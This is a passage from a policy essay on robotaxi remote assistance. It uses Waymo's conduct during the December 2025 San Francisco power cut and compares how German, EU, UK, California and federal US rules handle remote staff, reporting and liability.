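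The queue stops growing at this point only because a stationary car sends no new requests. By a rough calculation, more than 300 cars are waiting ten minutes after the power fails, and the queue is close to its full length after half an hour. On real streets it could be longer, because a stopped car can block others, which then need help too.

If all the agents work from one pool, the other 2,000 cars, which are nowhere near the power cut, also wait 8.4 minutes for an answer. About 130 of them are standing still at any time, perhaps in another state. Answering those cars first would cut their wait to about a minute and lengthen the wait in the area without power only from 8.4 to 8.7 minutes. Sorting requests by urgency can therefore get a faster answer to a car stopped on a fast road while barely delaying the rest, though it does not shorten the queue much.

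Halving the time per answer, however, would remove the queue, because the 70 agents could then handle 140 requests a minute and only about 112 would arrive. Yes-or-no questions might make this possible, though the answers might be less accurate.

### The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025

On Saturday, December 20, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city's customers. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its vehicles entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

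Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told a hearing of a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors on 2 March 2026 that the cars coped well at first, and that the backlog of confirmation requests built up as the outage continued into the evening.

At 4 p.m. Waymo was still telling reporters that it was serving the city and monitoring the situation. At 5.46 p.m. the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Tekedra Mawakana, the company's co-chief executive, about a car blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., but the messages suggest that Lurie did not know this straight away. At 8.24 p.m. Mawakana wrote that all the reported locations had been clear since before 7 p.m. This timeline comes from *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a San Francisco Chronicle article republished by Mass Transit.

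It is unclear whether the mayor caused the pause. GSMinfo reports that Waymo stopped the service because Lurie demanded it, and Lurie has said he phoned Mawakana to ask for the cars to be taken off the road. Waymo said at the hearing that it had suspended service after learning that the utility's estimates for restoring power were too optimistic, which does not rule out that Lurie's request also played a part.

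Waymo's emergency line for first responders was also overloaded. City staff called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. According to GSMinfo, the calls lasted almost three hours in total, and calls to 911 rose by 40%. A blackout would have increased 911 calls even without robotaxis, so the 40% rise does not measure Waymo's effect.

The 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in Waymo's own data lasted at least 53 hours in total. If only about 800 cars entered the area, each stopped about twice on average, and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, cannot be right to describe the figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals over the whole day, roughly four or five for every long stop, although ordinary congestion probably caused some of the stops.

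Staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually. According to SFCTA's summary of the hearing, first responders moved at least two of them, while Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, told the supervisors that the city had moved many. Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

After the pause, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves to avoid adding to the traffic. Gizmodo's *Waymo released a revealing postmortem on its San Francisco blackout meltdown* points out that some of the cars in pictures on social media were not stuck but parked and waiting their turn. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

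Soon after the outage, Smith suggested three possible explanations: the cars had lost their wireless links, they were rejecting the agents' advice, or Waymo's system for sorting and assigning requests could not keep up. Waymo's account of a backlog best fits the third, but it does not show whether Waymo had too few agents or used them badly. Smith also noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which agents answer requests matters. If one car is blocking five others, answering any of the five first achieves nothing.

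In comments reported by Fortune, Koopman called it an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, because the company could not help so many cars at once. The two kinds of failure are hard to separate, because a rule in the software made the cars request confirmation. Waymo's engineers wrote that rule when the fleet was much smaller, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The rule had worked in smaller power cuts, but the company did not adapt it before the fleet outgrew it.

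Waymo has since changed its software so that it can notify the whole fleet of a regional outage. Wang reports that, according to Jain's statement at the hearing, cars that receive the message no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark signals. The company has also introduced a system for prioritising problems and given its emergency line's staff more training. It declined to tell the supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many agents it has per vehicle, or when it would have more capacity.

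### What each remedy would risk

The next table applies five remedies to the invented fleet from the queue example. It ignores short random waits.

| Change | Minutes per request | Affected cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 456 |
| 20 more agents | 3.5 | 262 |
| 50 more agents | 1 | 91 |
| Half as many confirmation requests | 1 | 48 |
| Half of the affected cars parked off the road | 1 | 45 |
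| A fleet-wide message that makes the extra requests unnecessary | 1 | 8 |

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been free to cross at dark traffic lights without asking a remote agent to confirm. The risk is that a car will cross when it should not, either because it has mistaken a red light for a dark one or because another driver ignores the four-way stop. If cars mistook a red light for a dark one once in 10,000 crossings (an invented rate), there would be about a 50% chance of at least one such mistake on a day like 20 December. Whether the check prevents these mistakes depends on how often agents answer "no", which Waymo has not published.

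**More staff** would keep the human check and help with any surge, including those caused by floods and closed roads. But keeping 50 more agents on duty around the clock would mean hiring about 210 people on 40-hour weeks, and on an ordinary day almost 80% of the enlarged team would have nothing to do. A reserve would be cheaper. Waymo certifies agents separately for each type of request, so it could train other employees to answer only the question about dark signals. They would have little practice, and they would have to start within minutes because the queue in the example is nearly full after half an hour.

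More agents would not help a car that needs someone to move it. During questioning at the hearing, the idea came up that Waymo could pay a meal delivery company such as DoorDash to send people to stalled robotaxis. They might arrive sooner than a tow truck, but they would work in traffic, in the dark, with a vehicle they hardly know.

**Fleet-wide context.** Waymo chose this remedy, and it has by far the largest effect in the table. But one wrong message can affect hundreds of cars, whereas a wrong answer from an agent affects one. Power may return to some streets before others, so a car that has received a message about dark signals could approach a signal that has just turned red. The message should therefore make the ADS more likely to classify a signal as dark without overriding a red light that its cameras detect. The remedy also does not help with other problems, and could not have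 freed the cars whose batteries ran out on 4 July.

Koopman said that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, told the hearing that the company did not cancel trips immediately because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. That concern is reasonable on a dark December evening when trains are not running either. Parking hundreds of cars also takes time and space, and some cars may need an agent's help to park.

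Waymo could have stopped taking new bookings in the affected area and kept empty cars out of it, while letting cars with riders finish their journeys. The main drawbacks would have been lost fares and longer waits for people who needed a ride, and some pauses would turn out to be unnecessary. Queue length would be a good trigger for a pause because an operator can measure it minute by minute. In the invented example, a rule that started a pause after requests had outpaced agents' answers for five minutes would take effect before most of the queue had formed.

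All of these remedies except more confident cars depend on communications. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, which could bring down the mobile network along with the power. The operations centre could not then send the outage message, answer requests or recall the fleet, and many cars could stop, as they did in Wuhan. The cars would need onboard instructions for a long loss of contact, including where to park. Smith and Matt Wansley, also a legal scholar, have called for plans for emergencies in which communications fail and remote staff and recovery crews are overwhelmed. San Francisco's supervisors have asked Waymo to help the city and neighbouring Contra Costa County draw up such plans with a federal grant.

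## What the law requires to be reported, and to whom

What a company must disclose, and to whom, depends on where its vehicles drive. San Francisco's supervisors, for example, had to ask Waymo for its staffing figures and emergency plans because the state of California, not the city, issues robotaxi permits. The table compares four sets of rules.

| | Germany | EU vehicle approval | United Kingdom | California |
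|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which limits must the vehicle recognise? | Its technical limits and the edge of its approved area | The operational design domain (ODD) that the manufacturer declares | The conditions of its authorisation | The ODD in the company's permit |
| What must it tell the operations centre? | Faults, and proposed manoeuvres with data to judge them | Depends on the manufacturer's safety concept | Left to regulations | Location and status |
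| Who must respond, and how fast? | A technical supervisor, without delay | No fixed time | A licensed operator; details left to regulations | Remote staff, within 30 seconds, but only to emergency officials |
| Who answers for the outcome? | The vehicle's keeper, and the supervisor for their own duties | Left to national law | The authorised company and the licensed operator | The manufacturer |

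### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas, and added a detailed ordinance in 2022. Under section 1e of the Act, a vehicle must detect its limits. If it reaches one, develops a serious fault or comes to the edge of its operating area, it must enter a minimal risk condition in the safest place it can reach, with its hazard lights on.

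The vehicle must also perform this manoeuvre if it loses its radio link to the technical supervisor. The rule is cautious for a single vehicle, but a network failure would trigger the manoeuvre across a whole fleet, as may have happened in Wuhan.

The technical supervisor is a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as by crossing a solid line to pass a parked van, it must go to a minimal risk condition, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if the data are good enough and the manoeuvre would not endanger anyone. The vehicle must reject a manoeuvre that would put people at risk.

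The Act requires the vehicle to signal early enough for the supervisor to respond, but it does not give a response time in seconds. Once the vehicle has stopped in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact any passengers without delay. The 2022 ordinance, as issued, requires supervisors to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, as well as a driving licence.

In Germany, the vehicle's keeper, normally the company that runs it, must store data when the supervisor intervenes, when an accident or near miss occurs, and when operation is disrupted. The data include the communication link's latency and the commands sent to the vehicle. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand these data, so it could count interventions even if the company never published a figure.

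### The EU, the UN and the UK

EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of fully automated vehicles and leaves traffic law and liability to the member states. It allows for a "remote intervention operator", who supports the vehicle but does not drive it. After approval, manufacturers must report certain events to the authorities, even if there was no collision. These include driving outside the operational design domain (ODD) and failing to reach a minimal risk condition when one was needed.

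The UN's forum for vehicle rules has drafted a wider regulation on automated driving systems and planned to vote on it in June 2026. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management and reports from vehicles in service. UN vehicle regulations bind only the countries that apply them, and the United States uses its own standards.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility between two bodies, which can be the same company. An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. A vehicle counts as driving itself only if no individual is monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately in the driving. It can therefore meet this test when remote staff only answer occasional questions, but not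 when someone is watching it, ready to brake.

The Act leaves most of the operator's detailed duties to regulations, so an operations centre cannot work out its response times or reporting duties from the Act alone. The government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to bring in the full system in the second half of 2027.

### California's rules for remote staff

California adopted its current rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. The California DMV calls them the most comprehensive in the United States in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some took effect immediately, and the emergency-response provisions followed on 1 July, according to the policy database Digital Policy Alert.

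California requires every driverless vehicle to have a communication link through which it can request help and send its location and status. The company must monitor the vehicle and the link continuously, using a redundant network. It must also tell the state's DMV which data it monitors, what the vehicle can do if the link degrades, and who does what once a vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition. The rules do not list the faults or limits that a vehicle must report to its operations centre, so each company decides that for itself.

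California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines remote assistants and remote drivers, and the definitions also apply to commercial service. A remote assistant gives a vehicle information, advice or a new goal, or alerts the automated driving system that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition. A remote driver performs part or all of the dynamic driving task in real time, including steering and braking. By this definition, a Tesla agent who steered a car at 5 mph would be a remote driver. Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car forward at 2 mph is harder to classify.

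The distinction affects who can do the job:

| | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Driving licence | Valid | Valid, and held for the previous three years |
| Driving record | No requirement | At most one violation point and no at-fault injury crash in those three years; no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years |
| Training | Certified for each type of request | Certified for each type of remote driving task |
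| Limit on working hours | None | Only for heavy trucks |

The DMV has confirmed that foreign licences are valid, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a legislative hearing. Waymo's agents in the Philippines can therefore keep advising cars in California. Aurora's 12-hour shifts would also be allowed for remote assistants, but a remote driver of the same truck could drive for only 11 hours within a 14-hour period.

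A remote assistant must be able to immobilise a vehicle or bring it to a controlled stop in its current path. During a traffic stop, the assistant may not move the vehicle unless an officer directs it. The company must explain to the DMV how it assigns requests and calculates the number of agents it needs, but the rules set no minimum number.

The shortest deadlines protect emergency crews. Since July, remote staff must answer both a dedicated emergency telephone line and officials' calls over a vehicle's voice link within 30 seconds. The person who answers must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle, so a call centre that only takes messages would not comply. City staff made 31 calls to Waymo during the San Francisco power cut, lasting less than three hours in total, so a few people reserved for the emergency line could probably have answered most of them within 30 seconds.

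A vehicle's own request for help has no such deadline. In its safety case, the company must describe what triggers remote assistance, the response times, the average and maximum latency, and how it tested its operations against these delays. A regulator can judge from this whether the design makes sense, but the company does not have to state there how often its vehicles ask for help.

The rules also do not rule out stopping in a traffic lane. They define a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. To test without a driver, a company must certify that its system is Level 4 or 5. Smith thinks a car that pauses in a traffic lane to wait for help may belong at Level 3. If the DMV agreed, some companies' certifications would be in doubt.

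### What reaches the California DMV

Companies testing in California used to file disengagement reports, which listed each time a vehicle left autonomous mode because of a failure or for safety. The new rules abolished them. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports included precautionary and routine interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

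Companies now report crashes, miles travelled, serious system failures, hard braking and "vehicle immobilizations". According to the Assembly's briefing, all of these except hard braking must be reported for commercial service as well as testing. However, a system failure counts only if a test driver takes over because of it, which cannot happen in a driverless robotaxi. None of the reports is a general record of ODD exits or assistance requests.

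The immobilisation report is the most useful for studying remote operations. It covers a driverless vehicle that stops in an active lane, cannot continue, and has to be retrieved or driven by a person, on the spot or remotely. The company must state how long the vehicle stood there, whether remote assistance tried to move it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. The company must also report whether other vehicles from the same fleet were stuck within 50 metres, which could reveal gridlock like that seen in San Francisco.

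The definition of an immobilisation is narrow. On the day of the power cut, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and staff retrieved at least 63 cars by hand. If each retrieval corresponds to one stop, only about 4% of the long stops would clearly have counted as immobilisations. A car that blocked a junction for 20 minutes and left after a remote agent's answer might not be reported. The form does list "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" as a way to remove a vehicle, so the DMV may intend to include such cases. The DMV should settle this, because companies' figures won't be comparable if they read the definition differently.

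In hard-braking reports, companies testing vehicles must list the object that caused the ADS to brake, and "no recognized object" is one of the options. Many such entries could be a sign of false alarms from an oversensitive monitor.

### NHTSA's crash-reporting order

The main federal reporting duty comes from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since 16 June 2025. It applies to a crash if the ADS was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended.

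A company has five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, any vehicle needs towing or deploys an airbag, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. If the damage is below that amount, the company must still report the crash if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck something. The order also covers crashes that the vehicle contributed to without being hit, for example by braking suddenly in front of other cars.

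The order requires no report of an assistance request or an ODD exit if there is no crash. The next table shows how the federal and Californian rules apply to five events.

| Event in California | Report to NHTSA under the order | Report to the California DMV |
|---|---|---|
| A car requests help, gets an answer and drives on | No | No |
| A car leaves its ODD and stops safely at the roadside | No | No |
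| An agent's wrong answer leads to a violation without a crash | No | If police issue a notice, or the DMV asks |
| A car gets stuck in a lane and staff drive it away | No | Yes |
| A car hits a pedestrian | Within five days | Yes, the same report |

The federal crash report includes one question about limits, which is whether the vehicle was within its ODD. A company may claim that its answer and parts of its written account of the crash are confidential business information. NHTSA still receives the full report and decides whether the claim is justified. In the meantime, the public may not learn whether the vehicle crashed in conditions it was designed for.

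NHTSA can also act on incidents the order doesn't cover, as it did when media reports led it to investigate how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses. Such an investigation depends on someone noticing the problem, and if a robotaxi left its ODD on an empty road at night, there would probably be no public record of it.

The previous version of NHTSA's order required a first report of the most serious crashes within one day. Companies and others objected that this was a burden and made mistakes more likely, according to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026). The agency agreed to relax the requirement, partly because its own follow-up often began several days later. It estimates that reporting now takes the industry 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319, and has asked for approval to continue collecting the reports for three more years.

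### Calls for federal rules on remote assistance

Senator Edward J. Markey's office (2026) announced on 31 March that he was working on a bill to regulate remote assistance. The bill would set standards for agents' locations and qualifications and for the latency of the link, and would require companies to report on their operations. Markey also asked NHTSA to investigate. He was concerned about safety, national security and privacy, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

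The reporting requirement looks more valuable than a latency limit, which would matter mainly for remote driving.

Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, wants federal rules to guarantee backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman also think companies should meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. The San Francisco power cut supports this idea, since Waymo's confirmation rule had worked when it had fewer cars. Koopman would require companies to prove they could handle an earthquake. Disconnecting part of a fleet from the network, with safety drivers on board, would be a more convincing test than a written plan.

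The industry might raise objections to a federal bill similar to those it raised to California's draft rules. Companies argued that the draft duties for remote assistants and remote drivers did not match industry standards, and the DMV rewrote both definitions to follow SAE's J3016. The companies also opposed having to list every route for heavy trucks, because the list would be hard to maintain as services grew, and the DMV dropped that requirement.

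A shared definition makes reports easier to compare, and a list of every street could soon be out of date, so these changes do not show that regulators gave in on safety. But a definition borrowed from J3016 describes what an assistant does. It does not specify how many assistants a fleet needs or how accurate they must be.

### One wrong answer under three laws

Suppose a robotaxi stops for a school bus and sends a remote agent a question about whether the bus is loading. The agent wrongly answers "no", as happened in Austin, and the car illegally drives past without hurting anyone.

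**Germany.** The supervisor approves or rejects a manoeuvre, so a bare factual answer does not fit the system well. The car would have to propose driving past the bus and send the supervisor images of the scene. A supervisor who approved the manoeuvre without adequate data would breach a personal legal duty and might be penalised, depending on their own fault. The keeper would have to store data about the intervention.

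If the car had injured a child, the keeper would be liable for compensation even if not at fault. The manufacturer could also be liable if the car should have refused the manoeuvre. The victim would not first have to establish whether the person or the software made the decisive mistake.

**The United Kingdom.** Once the 2024 Act is fully in force, the authorised company would be responsible for the car driving past, and the licensed operator for how its staff handled the question. The regulator could fine either company, order it to change its practices, or suspend its authorisation or licence. The Act also makes it an offence for these companies to give the regulator false safety information, or to withhold safety information in certain circumstances.

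One weakness of dividing responsibility this way is that the operator could blame the software for an ambiguous question, while the developer blames the agent for a careless answer. This is less of a problem if one company holds both roles, as Waymo might. After an injury, the insurer would normally have to pay the victim first under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

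In California, the remote assistant would not be the driver, because the ADS was still driving. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees the violation can issue a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

The Californian notice has no set penalty, whereas a human driver would face a fine and, after enough violations, could lose their licence. Oddly, a company can face a federal civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for failing to report a minor crash to NHTSA, but no automatic fine when it receives a Californian notice because its vehicle passed a loading school bus.

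The DMV can still restrict or suspend a permit, as it did in November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. For testing permits, the grounds include an act or omission by the company's employees, agents or contractors that creates an unreasonable risk. An agent's wrong answer therefore counts against the company, even if the agent works for a contractor abroad. The legal blog Inside Global Tech points out in its account of the permit process that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk", so one wrong answer might not be enough, and it is unclear how many would be.

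The DMV might never find out about the remote agent. The notice must record the violation, the time, the place and whether the ADS was engaged, but it need not record whether a remote agent had answered a question. The car's crash recorder has to preserve the 30 seconds before a collision, but there was no collision here. The DMV can ask the company for more information, and can suspend a testing permit if the company refuses to answer, but it has to know that there is something to ask about. An easy way to close this gap would be to add a line to the company's 72-hour submission stating whether anyone had advised the car in the few minutes before the violation.

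After a traffic stop, a police officer leaves the notice in the car or gives it to a company representative, and the DMV depends on the company to forward it. The Assembly's briefing identifies this as another problem, because the department may not know if a company fails to do so. The briefing states that police do not have to send the DMV a copy, but the regulation requires them to if they issue the notice without stopping the car.

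### The dispute over request rates

The seven companies that Markey questioned keep secret how often their vehicles request remote assistance. A competitor could use the figures to judge how well a rival's software performs in a particular city, but critics say nobody outside the companies can assess the risk from remote assistance without these figures.

The critics are right that an error rate means little by itself. Suppose a fleet makes 500,000 trips a week and its agents answer 2% of requests wrongly. They would give 100 wrong answers a week if there were one request for every 100 trips, and 1,000 if there were one for every ten. The request and error rates are invented, but a regulator who knew only one of them could misjudge the number of mistakes by a factor of ten.

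A high rate of requests for remote help does not show that a vehicle drives badly, because many of the requests may be precautionary. A company under pressure to publish a low number could make its cars request help less often, even when they should. The old disengagement reports had a similar flaw because they counted precautionary interventions together with serious failures.

The DMV replaced those reports with narrower ones, and regulators could require similarly narrow reports on assistance requests. A company could report how many questions of each type its agents answered, how many answers it later found to be wrong, and how often a vehicle had to stop because no answer came in time. Questions about school buses, police officers and closed roads would need their own categories, since they would be lost among harmless requests in an overall average.

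The companies have a much weaker case for withholding data from a regulator than from the public. NHTSA already accepts confidential answers about the ODD in crash reports, and the California DMV receives descriptions of response times and staffing. A regulator could collect detailed request data in confidence and publish annual totals for each company, from which competitors would learn little about any one city.

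Smith wants Waymo to go further after an incident and explain what happened, what it does not yet know, what it will change, and when it has made the change. He also thinks its engineers should deal with local communities directly. Waymo could do all this without publishing its request rate. After the Austin incident, for example, it could have published the images its agent saw and the answers the agent could choose from.
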